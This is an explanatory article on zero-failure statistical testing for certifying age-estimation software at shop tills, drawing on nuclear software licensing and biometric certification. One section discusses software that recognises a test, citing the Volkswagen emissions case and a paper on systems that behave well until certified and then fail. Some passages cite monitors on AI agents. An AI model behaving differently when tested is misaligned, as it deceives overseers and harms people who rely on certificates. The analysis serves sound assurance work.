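The guarantee depends on the threshold being the highest of N fair draws, so choosing among results after seeing them can undermine it. Suppose a vendor submits ten equally good models whose errors are unrelated. The assessor sets a threshold for each on the same 59 under-18s, and the shop buys the model with the lowest threshold. That threshold is probably low partly by chance. The Chance that the model's true failure rate exceeds 5% is 39%, compared with 4.8% for a single model chosen before the test.

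Models from one vendor usually make similar mistakes, so the true figure will often be lower. The safest remedy is for the vendor to choose a model using other photographs and submit only that one. Otherwise the assessor can divide the 5% among the ten models, which raises the number of cases needed from 59 to 104. The same problem affects a shop that compares certificates from ten vendors and buys the product with the lowest threshold or the highest true negative rate. The 5% applies to all the certificates together, not to the ones that look best.

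Discarding a photograph because its estimate is high has a similar effect. If the assessor always drops the highest of 59 estimates and sets the threshold by the next highest, the chance that the true failure rate exceeds 5% rises to 20%. An assessor may remove a photograph under a rule written before the test, but not because of its estimate.

Tong and colleagues' proof also requires the developer to train the model without the test cases. Otherwise, the threshold may be too low for people the model wasn't trained on. The threshold applies only to the type of camera used in the test. If a new camera makes everyone look two years older, a threshold of 27 protects no better than 25 did with the original camera.

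### A ranking that reversed

The other test of the procedure used two neural networks, CORAL-CNN and OR-CNN, and the face database Morph2. Both networks date from the 2010s, so the results are of little use for judging current products, but they show how the number of cases can change which system looks better.

CORAL-CNN and OR-CNN both estimate age by classifying a person as over 20 or not, over 21 or not, and so on. CORAL-CNN's design keeps the results consistent, while OR-CNN can classify someone as over 30 but not over 29. For three models of each network, Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set a threshold on each of their nested test sets. The table shows the share of people labelled as aged 25 to 49 that each model then let through.

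| Positive cases | CORAL-CNN, three models | OR-CNN, three models |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66%, 67%, 76% | 78%, 85%, 86% |
| 200 | 57%, 67%, 67% | 48%, 69%, 81% |
| 600 | 57%, 59%, 59% | 48%, 51%, 55% |
| 1,550 | 57%, 59%, 44% | 9%, 23%, 36% |

With 60 cases, every OR-CNN model beat every CORAL-CNN model. With 600 cases the order was reversed, and with 1,550 the gap was very large. CORAL-CNN also had the lower average error in its developers' own tests. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues suggest that OR-CNN makes more of the largest errors. A small test would usually miss these, while a large one would probably include some.

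This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers tested all six models on the same photographs and counted only each model's highest estimate, so a few unusual faces may have decided the order, and a different random set of 60 might have changed it. They could have checked this by drawing many sets of 60 and reporting how often each model ranked first. The labelled ages are also probably 16 years too low.

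Judging by the table, a shop that ranked vendors with a 60-case test and then asked the winner to meet a 0.2% limit could end up with the worse system. Buyers should therefore compare vendors on a test as large as the one the winner will have to pass.

### The price of one extreme case

A single extra under-18 in the test can raise the threshold a great deal. After 600 cases, the first OR-CNN model let through 48% of the older group and might have been of some use to a shop. After another 950, it let through 9%, because the highest estimate among those 950 photographs had raised the threshold.

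Such a result can make good software look bad. Suppose a program has the same bell-shaped errors as in the simulation, but also estimates the age of one in 1,000 under-18s as 40, perhaps because of glare on the lens. At a threshold of 26, its failure rate is about 0.13%, which meets a 0.2% limit, and it lets through 74% of adults aged 18 to 50. But a 1,500-case test has a 78% chance of including at least one such error. If it does, the threshold rises to 40 or more, and at most 32% of those adults get through.

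With the threshold fixed at 26, the same program would fail a 1,500-case test 86% of the time. A good product is therefore little better off under the 2024 procedure, which gives it a certificate that few shops would want.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues think outliers are perhaps the main reason researchers avoid zero-failure tests, and they propose using a carefully curated test set. Mislabelled cases tend to make thresholds of this kind too cautious, as *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) found for Tong and colleagues' method. But clean data can't help a program that really mistakes one under-18 in 1,000 for a 40-year-old. To pass, it would need a better model or a test that allows some failures.

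A regulator can also set a lower and an upper limit on the threshold before the test. A shop with a Challenge 25 policy could set the threshold at 25 or just above the highest estimate, whichever is higher. The limit on the failure rate still holds, because a higher threshold never lets through more under-18s, and the threshold is never below the age that staff already use. The regulator could also refuse to certify software whose threshold is above 30, say, or whose true negative rate is below 60%. That spares shops from products they could not use, but it means that software can fail the test again. The share of false certificates then again depends on what vendors submit, and the regulator needs a rule for what a vendor may do after a failure.

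## Running the test, and what to do after a failure

A vendor whose software misses one under-18 out of 299 will usually want to try again. The assessor can allow a retest without weakening the certificate if both sides agreed on the rules for it before the first run.

### The order of work

Nuclear regulators have had to settle these rules for reactor software. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of organisations from nine countries, requires testers to write down the acceptance criteria and the expected outputs before a test. They must record and investigate every anomaly, work independently of the developers, and put any significant exchange with them in writing. Most of this carries over to a till:

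1. The vendor hands over one version of the software. The assessor notes its version number, threshold and camera settings, and keeps a digital fingerprint of the files, so that anyone can check later whether the tills run the same program.
2. The assessor defines a failure, including the awkward outcomes. If the software crashes and the till calls an assistant, nobody under 18 has got through. If it crashes and the sale goes ahead, that is a missed case.
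3. The assessor fixes the limit, the confidence, the number of cases, the number of misses allowed, the rules for discarding a photograph and the event that ends the test.
4. Both sides agree how many attempts the vendor may have, and on which faces.
5. The assessor runs the cases and logs every attempt. If a vendor watches the results and withdraws at the first miss, that counts as an attempt too.
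6. The assessor publishes the result, together with the number of attempts behind it.

Stopping at the first miss saves time, but only if the cases are in random order. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a reactor test in which the cases were run in batches for convenience, one type of accident at a time. The testers then had to finish all the cases before counting failures, because the first failure can come much earlier or later in a sorted list than in a random one. The same problem arises if an assessor runs all the cases involving 17-year-olds first.

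### What a free retest does to the claim

Suppose the claim is a failure rate below 1%, which takes 299 failure-free cases to support at 95% confidence. Software that fails in exactly 1% of cases has a 5% chance of passing. If the vendor may keep resubmitting it and the assessor uses new faces each time, the chance of at least one pass in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 14% for three attempts and 40% for ten. Littlewood and Wright point out that a program nobody repairs will eventually pass, whatever its failure rate, if the tester keeps repeating the test. A shop that sees only the final certificate can't tell that the software passed after repeated attempts.

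The remedy is to divide the 5% among the attempts, as one would among separate groups. Each test then needs 408 cases if three attempts are allowed, and 528 if ten are. An assessor who doesn't want to set a maximum can allot 2.5% to the first attempt, 1.25% to the second, and so on, halving the share each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first three tests then need 368, 437 and 505 cases, and each later test needs about 69 more than the one before.

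Planned retests make good vendors much more likely to pass. Software that misses one in 1,000 under-18s has a 74% chance of passing a single 299-case test, but a 96% chance of passing at least one of three 408-case tests.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues rely on repeat tests being cheap, but 299 new faces would cost about £15,000 at the £50 per child suggested in the government's data study. Repeat tests also strengthen the evidence only if every run is counted, including the failed ones. Three clean runs of 299 are equivalent to one clean run of 897, which lowers the upper limit on the error rate to 0.33%. One clean run after two failed ones doesn't support even the original 1% limit at 95% confidence.

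### After one miss

One miss in 299 cases is weak evidence either way. At 95% confidence, it is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.6%, but also with a rate far below 1%. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes that tests of AI agents return one of three verdicts, pass, fail or inconclusive. The same verdicts would suit a test of a till, if the assessor runs all 299 cases. Seven or more misses would be good evidence that the software breaks the 1% limit, because software exactly at the limit does that badly only about 3% of the time. One to six misses would be inconclusive.

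The simplest response to a failure is to reject the software permanently. That keeps the chance of a false pass at 5%, but it also rejects a quarter of the products that are ten times better than the claim. It is hard to enforce, because a vendor can retrain the model, rename it and apply again. Littlewood and Wright doubt that a regulator could often insist on scrapping a system. They suggest that even if one did, the replacement might deserve a harder test, because the first failure is some evidence that the developers are not very good or that the problem is difficult.

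Another option is a plan that allows a few misses from the start. The assessor adds up the chances of every number of misses that the plan allows, and picks enough cases to keep the total at or below 5% for software at the limit. With one miss allowed and a limit of 1%, the condition is

0.99ᴺ + N × 0.01 × 0.99ᴺ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

and the smallest N that satisfies it is 473. With two misses allowed, it is 628. The table gives the chance of passing under each plan.

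| True failure rate | 299 cases, no misses | 473 cases, up to one | 628 cases, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 200 | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1 in 500 | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 92% | 97% |

All three plans protect the shop equally well against software at the limit. The longer ones mainly protect vendors with good products from bad luck, since a single mislabelled photograph no longer decides the result. At £50 a face, going from 299 cases to 473 costs an extra £8,700, which such a vendor might gladly pay.

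Ivrissimtzis and colleagues object that an allowance for misses is ambiguous. An assessor can largely answer this by publishing the calculation, which shows that one miss in 473 supports the same claim as none in 299. A regulator would still find it awkward to certify software that let a child through during the test. The reactor regulator in Littlewood and Wright's account had a better reason to insist on zero. Engineers could find and remove the fault behind each failure, and it seemed wrong to license a safety system with a known fault, however good the statistics. A vendor usually can't fix a neural network's error on a single face in that way, so the case for allowing a miss or two is stronger for age estimation than for reactors.

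However, the assessor must choose the plan before the test. Suppose the assessor starts with 299 cases, sees a miss, extends the test to 473 cases with one miss allowed, and then, if necessary, to 628 with two allowed. Each plan on its own gives software at the limit a 5% chance of passing, but the three in succession give it a 9% chance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses the same practice, called *optional stopping*, in road tests of automated driving, where a developer who has missed the target might drive further.

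### When the vendor repairs the software

Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the count after a repair can be too lenient, because it ignores the failure. It seems cautious because the software also gets no credit for the cases it handled before the failure. In their example, a regulator wants 99% confidence that a reactor's protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. They assume a uniform prior, so the first test takes 4,602 cases.

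Their rule counts every case already tested, including the failures. It requires a total of 6,635 cases after one failure, 8,402 after two and 10,041 after three. If the first failure comes on case 1,000, the repaired system has to handle another 5,635 cases without a failure, about 1,000 more than in the original test. If it comes on the last case of the original test, another 2,033 are enough. Simply restarting the test therefore requires too few cases after an early failure and more than the rule does after a late one.

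They prefer a stricter version, in which the regulator asks how likely the system is to handle a set number of future demands without failing. A failure then always makes the next test longer than the last, even if the failure came on the final case. For a shop that wants a 95% chance of no illegal sale in the next 100 under-age attempts, one failure raises the total number of test cases from about 1,900 to about 3,850.

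These rules give a probability that the software is good enough, and that probability depends on the starting assumption. They do not keep the chance of a false pass at 1%. If the repairs make no difference and the system fails once in 1,000 demands, its chance of passing under the first version of the rule rises from 1% to about 1.6% after one repair and 2% after two, and it keeps rising with each further repair the regulator allows.

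The starting assumption also matters more after a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reworks the example for an assessor who will state only how likely the failure rate is to lie in each of three broad ranges, and takes the worst case that fits those statements. For a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands, Littlewood and Wright required 4,602 test cases with no failures, or 9,229 with one. In one version of the reworked example, the figures are 46,861 and 52,320. If the ranges are too coarse at the low end, no number of failure-free cases is enough once there has been a failure.

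Littlewood and Wright assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. A repair should lower it, since random tests tend to find the most frequent faults first (Littlewood and Strigini, *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, 1997), but nobody knows by how much, and Littlewood and Wright admit that a bad repair could make the system worse without limit. That risk is greater for a neural network, because retraining may change its estimate of every face. A retrained model needs a new test, which should therefore use new faces and count as another of the vendor's attempts.

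### Checking the results as they come in

An assessor who checks the results after every case, and stops when they look good, will eventually pass software at the limit. Sequential tests avoid this by raising the standard to allow for the repeated checks. Abraham Wald's classic version, published in 1945, can need far fewer cases than a fixed plan. In an example from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), it takes about 58 sessions to tell an AI agent that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time. A fixed plan takes 184, although that figure comes from a very cautious formula. Both numbers assume that the tester follows a stopping rule set in advance.

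Newer methods are *anytime-valid*: the assessor may stop at any time, for any reason. Most of them work like a series of bets. The assessor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on each customer that the software will make the right decision, at odds that would be fair if it missed exactly 1%. In one version, each correct decision raises the stake by about 0.9% and each miss cuts it to a tenth. The software passes if the stake ever reaches £20. If the software misses 1% or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected stake never exceeds £1, and the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20. *Safe Testing* (2019) compares this to a casino, where no rule for when to go home lets a visitor profit on average. It also shows that the guarantee still holds if the assessor sees one batch of results, then decides to order another and carry the stake over.

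*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses such bets for audits in which the auditor also chooses the next case based on earlier results. Its formula for a pass can be used to calculate how many more cases this flexibility requires. The table applies the formula to the 1% limit, counting from the first case of a random sample. The assessor has to tune the bets in advance to the failure rate that good software might have.

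| Misses so far | Fixed plan | Bets tuned to 1 miss in 1,000 | Bets tuned to 1 miss in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 cases | 332 cases | 595 cases |
| 1 | 473 | 587 | 734 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 | 872 |

With the bets in the middle column, a clean test takes 11% more cases than the fixed plan, and a test with two misses needs 34% more. But the assessor doesn't have to decide beforehand how many misses to allow. Software that misses one in 1,000 eventually passes, after about 445 cases on average, whereas a quarter of such products fail the 299-case test. Bad software may never pass or fail, so the regulator still needs to set a maximum number of cases or charge a fee for each one.

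A cruder stopping rule can require far more trials. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), a tester asks an AI agent the same question repeatedly and stops once the most common answer is certain. Under the anytime-valid rule, whose guarantee holds whenever the tester stops, the tester needs at least 53 answers even if they all agree, but the budget allowed only 20. The rule used in the experiments could allow stopping after nine, but without that guarantee. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) propose stopping a fixed-sample test early once its final result is very likely. That saves little in a zero-failure test, because a single late miss reverses the result. After 289 clean cases out of 299, software whose miss rate is exactly at the allowed limit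 still has about a 10% chance of a miss in the last ten.

Zhou and colleagues describe audits with a different purpose from a zero-failure test. The auditor searches for a group on which the system performs poorly, such as girls with heavy make-up, and tests two opposing claims. The first is that the system meets the standard for every group above a certain size. The second is that the search will eventually find a group for which it doesn't. The system fails the audit if there is evidence against the first claim and passes if there is evidence against the second.

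An auditor can fail a system quickly, sometimes after about 20 cases. A pass takes longer, because a search that has found nothing may still find something later. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do better than chance at passing a system before a budget set in advance runs out, and their formula starts counting only after that point. An auditor with a budget of 500 cases, using the bets in the middle column, could not pass any system before about case 830.

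A pass also depends on how good the search was. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues planted a weakness in a simulated system's chemistry answers, and audits with a fixed sampling plan often passed the system. As with debug testing, a pass doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary customers. A regulator could use such an audit to look for weak groups, and keep a random sample for the claim about the overall failure rate.

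### Test sets that vendors learn from

New faces are expensive, so assessors will be tempted to reuse old ones. Suppose software misses 3% of under-18s, or about nine faces in a set of 299. If the assessor tells the vendor after each attempt which face caused the failure, the vendor can train the model to recognise that face. After about nine repairs the software passes, but it may still miss 3% of other under-18s.

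Reusing a set of photographs does much less harm if the vendor has never seen them and is told only that the software failed. The vendor's next version then can't depend on the faces in the set, because failing any other set would have produced the same message. Each bad version still has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of three passes is at most 15% on a single set, hardly more than the 14% on three new sets. The 408-case test therefore works for three attempts even if they all use the same 408 faces.

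This no longer holds once the vendor learns anything more. The 2024 procedure reports a threshold and a true negative rate, so a vendor could submit many slightly different versions and keep the changes that lower the threshold. A certifier who tests several vendors on one set also has to assume that the vendors talk to each other. The safest policy is to tell failed vendors nothing about individual faces, and to replace the set once a vendor has passed or used up the agreed attempts.

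### Updates after the certificate

The nuclear task force does not distinguish between major and minor software changes in safety systems, because a small change made wrongly can be as dangerous as a large one. If a developer switches to a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code), the affected software needs a new test unless the developer can show that the machine code is the same.

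A till vendor could meet a similar standard for changes that shouldn't affect the age estimates, such as a new screen layout. The assessor runs the old and new versions on the stored photographs. If every estimate is identical, the old version's clean record also applies to the new one. If any differ, the model has changed and needs a new test. Frequent updates use up the error allowance, just as retests do. A vendor that releases a new model every month, each with its own 95% test, could have up to a 46% chance of passing at least one bad model in a year.

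Some changes happen without the shop's knowledge. In an illustrative example, Bhardwaj describes a customer-service agent that sends 93% of requests to the right department on Monday but only 71% by Wednesday, after the supplier has updated the underlying model without telling anyone. A shop whose age software runs on the vendor's servers faces the same risk. It could send the same few photographs every morning and ask the vendor to explain any change in the estimates.

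### Software that recognises a test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The full emissions controls ran only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, because the cars passed those. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference between laboratory and road emissions by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

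Age-estimation software could recognise a test from a plain background, or from hundreds of children in a row. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a stricter test can't solve this. In the paper's model, an attacker leaves a system alone until it is certified, then interferes. If the system fails at rate *p* when left alone and at rate *v* under attack, and has a probability *s* of being certified, the attack adds an average of H × (v − p) × s failures over the next H uses. More test cases reduce that number only by lowering *s*, and a regulator who wants good products on the market can't make *s* very small.

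The same arithmetic holds for a dishonest vendor. If software misses one under-18 in 1,000 during a 299-case test but one in five at the till, it has a 74% chance of being certified. On average, the next 1,000 under-age attempts then lead to about 147 extra illegal sales.

Checks after certification help. In one of Singh's experiments with AI agents, a monitor that could withdraw the certificate cut security violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, although the agents also carried out fewer tasks. For tills, the closest equivalent to a road test is an unannounced test purchase by an under-18 volunteer. If the software lets one in five under-age buyers through, 14 visits have a 96% chance of catching it at least once. To detect a rate of one in 100 as reliably, inspectors would need about 310 visits.

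## Zero-failure results in nuclear, biometric and age-check certification

EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, has used zero-failure results to justify new control software. An industry body for online sign-in uses the same arithmetic as part of certifying fingerprint and face recognition, and at least one age-estimation product has a certificate that lists no failures. In each case, the formula can be used to calculate how strong a claim the published numbers support.

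### New control software at Dungeness B

At Dungeness B, a nuclear power station in Kent, the computer system that processed plant data and raised alarms for the operators was becoming obsolete. Its replacement contained a large amount of software, and EDF wanted evidence that the more critical parts would fail on fewer than one demand in 100. A *demand* is an occasion when the plant needs the software to act. *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System* (Gough and Kuball, 2014) reports 395 tests without a failure and claims at least 98% confidence that the target was met.

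The arithmetic is right. Software that failed on one demand in 100 would pass all 395 tests with probability 0.99³⁹⁵, or 1.9%, which gives 98.1% confidence. EDF needed only 390 tests for 98% confidence and would have needed 459 for 99%.

Showing that the tests resembled real demands is harder. Gough and Kuball credit careful test design and many supporting tools and procedures. Kuball (2024) describes the general method that EDF uses in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*. Engineers write an *operational profile*, a model of how often each situation arises in use, and a program draws tests from it at random, each independent of the ones before. An *oracle*, any reliable way to tell a right response from a wrong one, then checks every result.

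In one of Kuball's later examples, engineers tested a controller that vents steam pressure by simulating the plant and randomly varying the starting pressure and how fast it rose. They checked the new controller's responses against those of a model controller and the obsolete controller it was to replace. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a similar study of a test reactor. Researchers simulated accident scenarios from an existing risk analysis to produce realistic inputs, fed these automatically to the reactor's digital system, and recorded whether it sent the shutdown signal.

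The profile can be the weakest part of a zero-failure test. When EDF tested relays that protect the motors of the reactor's gas circulators, it gave four kinds of electrical fault a weight of 25% each in every operating sequence. Real faults are unlikely to be so evenly spread. If one kind makes up half of real demands but only a quarter of the tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is twice what the formula gives. The relay tests cost £50,000 to £70,000 and took about two years, partly because of the pandemic.

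### When the first run fails

In two of Kuball's three examples of statistical testing, the first run exposed a configuration error. One of those two examples is an alarm made of two devices. The first detects when the strain on a component changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds, and the second raises the alarm. EDF could not test the devices together thousands of times, so it tested each one separately about 3,000 times, with a stricter target than the 1% it wanted for the whole alarm.

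The detector missed some changes that were only just large enough to count. An undocumented feature rounded its time setting down to the nearest five seconds. A strain that rises steadily by 60 units in seven seconds rises by only about 43 in five, so the alarm did not go off. The engineers changed the configuration and ran a new set of tests with no failures.

A second attempt normally weakens a zero-failure result, but it barely weakens this one. If EDF allowed each device half of the chain's 1%, a device exactly at that limit would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and doubling that chance makes no practical difference. An assessor whose tests are cheap can afford to run enough of them to get this safety margin, but one who pays £50 for every child's photograph usually can't.

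The second device restarted more slowly than expected after a power cut, sometimes responded late, and flashed its output when an input changed. EDF checked with the manufacturer, accepted all three behaviours and added them to the operating instructions. That may well be sound engineering, but a zero-failure test needs a written definition of failure that covers such cases in advance. Otherwise, the tester can reclassify a failure as acceptable behaviour after seeing it.

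### What nuclear regulators want besides the tests

The 2022 revision of the common position by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software recommends statistical testing "where practicable" to support a reliability target. Its example is about 50,000 tests without a failure (the formula gives 46,050) to show a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands at 99% confidence. If each test took a minute, as with the strain detector, 50,000 tests would take 35 days of continuous running.

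Like Ladkin and Littlewood, the regulators want realistic, independent tests and an oracle that catches every failure. They add that the testing tools must not malfunction during the run. Engineers who use a simulator to generate the inputs must also validate the simulator.

Even then, a clean run is only part of the case. The task force requires three independent kinds of evidence:

- the quality of the development process
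- the adequacy of the finished product
- the competence of the people involved throughout

For software that existed before the project, the regulator may also want a convincing record of use elsewhere. The regulator and the licensee must agree at the start which evidence the licensee will produce, how and when. The same positions apply to artificial intelligence, including machine learning.

The task force treats with "extreme caution" any claim that a single system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. It also forbids a plant from multiplying the failure rates of four systems that each fail one time in ten to claim a combined rate of one in 10,000. The multiplication is valid only if the systems fail independently. A shop would make the same mistake if it multiplied the age-check software's miss rate by the shop assistant's, because a 17-year-old who looks 26 to the camera probably looks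 old to the assistant too.

British practice divides the evidence in the same way. Kuball describes two "legs": an assessment of how the manufacturer built the device, and independent checks by the plant's operator or its agent. Statistical testing is one of many options for the second leg, and it can also help fill gaps in the first. For the UK version of the EPR reactor, the regulator ONR listed statistical testing and static analysis, which examines code without running it, among the independent checks on the protection system.

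### The research behind EDF's tests

Much of the method came from John May's group at Bristol. According to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, the obstacle was creating the tests, not the statistics. The researchers had to find ways to simulate a device's surroundings, such as the course of a reactor accident, and to draw tests at random from those simulations. They later extended the method to "smart" devices, such as sensors with software inside, which new reactors use in large numbers.

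In one of their early trials, which bears on the argument about operational and debug testing, they applied statistical tests to a turret-control system that had already gone through the industry's standard tests. The statistical tests found every fault that the standard ones had found, and some new ones. A long run of random tests can therefore find many faults, even though six random tests usually find none in Frankl and colleagues' worked example.

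In 2017, EDF proposed running 50,000 tests on the final release of the protection software for a new plant at Hinkley Point C. If none failed, EDF could say with 99% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.0092%, just under one in 10,000. In the University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy*, EDF calls statistical testing "key additional evidence" for regulatory approval.

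Both Bristol documents promote the university's research, and the first was written for a national exercise that grades universities on their influence. May's group also has a link to EDF, since Kuball worked in the group until 2007 and then led this kind of testing at the company. Stronger evidence comes from a senior ONR inspector, who calls the research a major factor in the regulator's decision to recommend statistical testing in its guidance.

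### Fingerprints and faces

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without a password, certifies fingerprint, face, eye and voice recognition systems. It also certifies software that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. A *false acceptance* occurs when the system mistakes one person for another, and a *false rejection* occurs when it turns away the right person. If impostors are the positive cases, a false acceptance is a missed case and a false rejection is a false alarm. Version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) limits both.

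| Certification level | People tested | Limit on false acceptances | Limit on false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, BioLevels 1 and 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% |
| Sign-in, BioLevels 1+ and 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% |
| Selfie and document, Level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% |
| Selfie and document, Level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 7%, or 5% if the document sends its photograph electronically |

(One passage gives BioLevel 2 a limit of 0.01% on false acceptances. A test of 25 people could not support that, so the 1% in the summary of levels is presumably what FIDO intends.)

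Each person registers and then signs in ten times, with changes in lighting and expression for faces, or in pressure and moisture for fingers. One sign-in may include several attempts. The vendor sets the threshold, which stays the same for the whole test. The laboratory stores the recordings and later compares each person's recordings with the other people's registered data, so nobody has to play the impostor.

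Twenty-five people form 300 different pairs (25 × 24/2), 100 form 4,950, and 245 form 29,890. If the software confuses nobody, FIDO applies the rule of three at 80% confidence, which replaces the 3 with 1.61. Dividing 1.61 by the number of pairs gives limits of 0.54%, 0.033% and 0.0054%, all within the requirement.

At 80% confidence, software exactly at the limit has a 20% chance of passing, compared with 5% at the usual 95% confidence. FIDO argues that vendors aim well below the limit because they don't want to fail. That is probably true of careful vendors, but testing is also needed to keep careless vendors' software from being certified. At 95% confidence, 4,950 pairs are only enough to support a limit of 0.06%, nearly twice what Level 2 allows.

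### Counting the same people more than once

FIDO's zero-failure rule for false rejections cautiously counts each person once, so the 2,450 genuine sign-ins from a test of 245 people count as only 245. If 25 people are tested with no false rejections, the upper limit on the false rejection rate is 1.61/25, or 6.4%, just under the 7% allowed. The rule for false acceptances likewise counts each pair of people once, although ten recordings per person allow 597,800 comparisons among 245 people.

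The pairs are still not independent, because each of the 245 people appears in 244 of them. Suppose that 0.4% of people have registered data so poor that it matches anybody. The false-acceptance rate is then 0.4%, 40 times the limit. But a random group of 245 has a 37% chance of containing no such person, and the software would then pass without a mistake. The 245 people can form only 122 independent pairs, with nobody in common, which is enough to support a limit of 1.3% at 80% confidence. Real errors are probably spread more evenly than in this example, so the effective number of cases is between 122 and 29,890.

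If the software makes any mistakes, FIDO uses a different method, the *bootstrap*. The laboratory draws people at random from the test group, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error rate. It does this at least 1,000 times to see how much the rate varies. Because the laboratory draws whole people, the method partly accounts for the links between comparisons. In a FIDO simulation of 298,900 comparisons with errors scattered at random, software could make 23 mistakes and still meet the 0.01% limit. But if the data contain no mistakes, neither do any of the samples, and the bootstrap gives a limit of zero. FIDO therefore uses the rule of three when there are no mistakes, although that rule does not account for linked comparisons.

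In fingerprint and eye tests, one person can count as several subjects. The laboratory excludes comparisons between two fingers of the same person, so 123 people with two fingers each provide 30,012 comparisons. These come from only 7,503 pairs of people. If all four comparisons between two people always had the same outcome, the limit would be 0.021% instead of FIDO's 0.0054%. Different fingers have different prints, so the correct limit is probably much closer to FIDO's figure.

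### What a FIDO certificate leaves out

If the system can't register someone after three tries, the laboratory replaces that person with someone else. The false-rejection rate therefore excludes people whose fingers or faces the system can't record. The test group contains nobody under 18 and, as far as possible, no identical twins. FIDO allows a laboratory to discard other data only for reasons that were fixed in advance and have nothing to do with the scores. Where the laboratory runs the software, the vendor is not allowed to keep the test images.

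The comparison of recordings also covers only impostors who make no effort to imitate the real user. FIDO tests fakes separately, with 15 people and 14 kinds of fake, such as copies of a face or finger. BioLevel 1 allows up to 15% of fakes of any one kind to succeed, and BioLevel 2 allows up to 7%. A buyer who saw only the 1% limit on false acceptances could easily miss these higher limits.

At BioLevels 1 and 2, the vendor must also declare a false-acceptance rate of at most 0.01%, based on its own data. The laboratory checks that the average rate in its bootstrap samples is no higher than the declared one. A test with no false acceptances always passes this check, however few people took part. If the software confuses one pair of people in 1,000, ten times the declared rate, and always treats the same pair the same way, a test of 25 people still has a 74% chance of finding no such pair.

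FIDO's optional bias check has a different weakness, which is that software can pass even if it rejects too many people in one group. The false-rejection rate must be below 6% in each group by age, sex and skin tone, but a group may contain little more than 50 people. FIDO chose 6% so that a vendor would have less than a 5% chance of failing a group through bad luck, which protects vendors more than users. If the software's true false-rejection rate for a group is 8%, 50 people are tested, and each person's ten sign-ins either all succeed or all fail, the group passes about 23% of the time.

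### The Paravision certificate

In 2025 the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certifier, tested age-estimation software from the San Francisco company Paravision on 318 people aged 17 to 20. The software estimated none of them to be over 25, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision age estimation aces Challenge 25 test in ACCS evaluation*. It returned an estimate for every photograph, with an average error of 1.37 years.

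If the 318 were a random sample of people that age, the failure rate is below 0.94% at 95% confidence. A shop selling alcohol needs the failure rate for under-18s, but the published figures don't show how many of the 318 were 17. If a quarter were, or about 80 people, their results alone would show only that the failure rate for 17-year-olds is below 3.7% at the same confidence.

The older participants' results can still be evidence in the software's favour. A 20-year-old should be easier to mistake for someone over 25 than a 17-year-old. If the software misjudges 17-year-olds no more often than the whole group on average, the limit of 0.94% holds for them too, and for younger children if it misjudges them even less often. This assumption is plausible, and the certifier could support it by publishing the software's highest age estimate for participants of each age.

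The certificate is much less informative about the adults the software would stop. Everyone in the test was 20 or younger, so there is no true negative rate. A program that ignored the photograph and always estimated 18 and a half would also put nobody over 25. If the four ages were equally common, its average error would be one year, better than Paravision's. Paravision's software surely does more than that, but measuring how much more would require a test with older adults.

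Paravision (2025) also announced "100% precision" for both sexes and three ranges of skin tone. In statistics, precision usually means the share of a program's positive verdicts that are correct, but here it appears to mean the share of people the software did not judge to be over 25. Paravision doesn't give the size of any group. If the three skin-tone groups were equal, each had 106 people, and zero failures among 106 people supports an upper limit of 2.8% on the failure rate. Paravision quotes the certifier's praise for a "narrow confidence interval" but doesn't give the interval.

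### NIST's running comparison

NIST publishes each algorithm's error rates at set thresholds and the share of photographs for which the software returns no estimate, but it does not issue pass or fail results.

The first results came out in May 2024. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS* reports that error rates in the Challenge 25 test ranged from 4.7% for Incode to 35.3% for Neurotechnology. In a later update, the lowest rate was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, for a Dermalog algorithm, according to Biometric Update.

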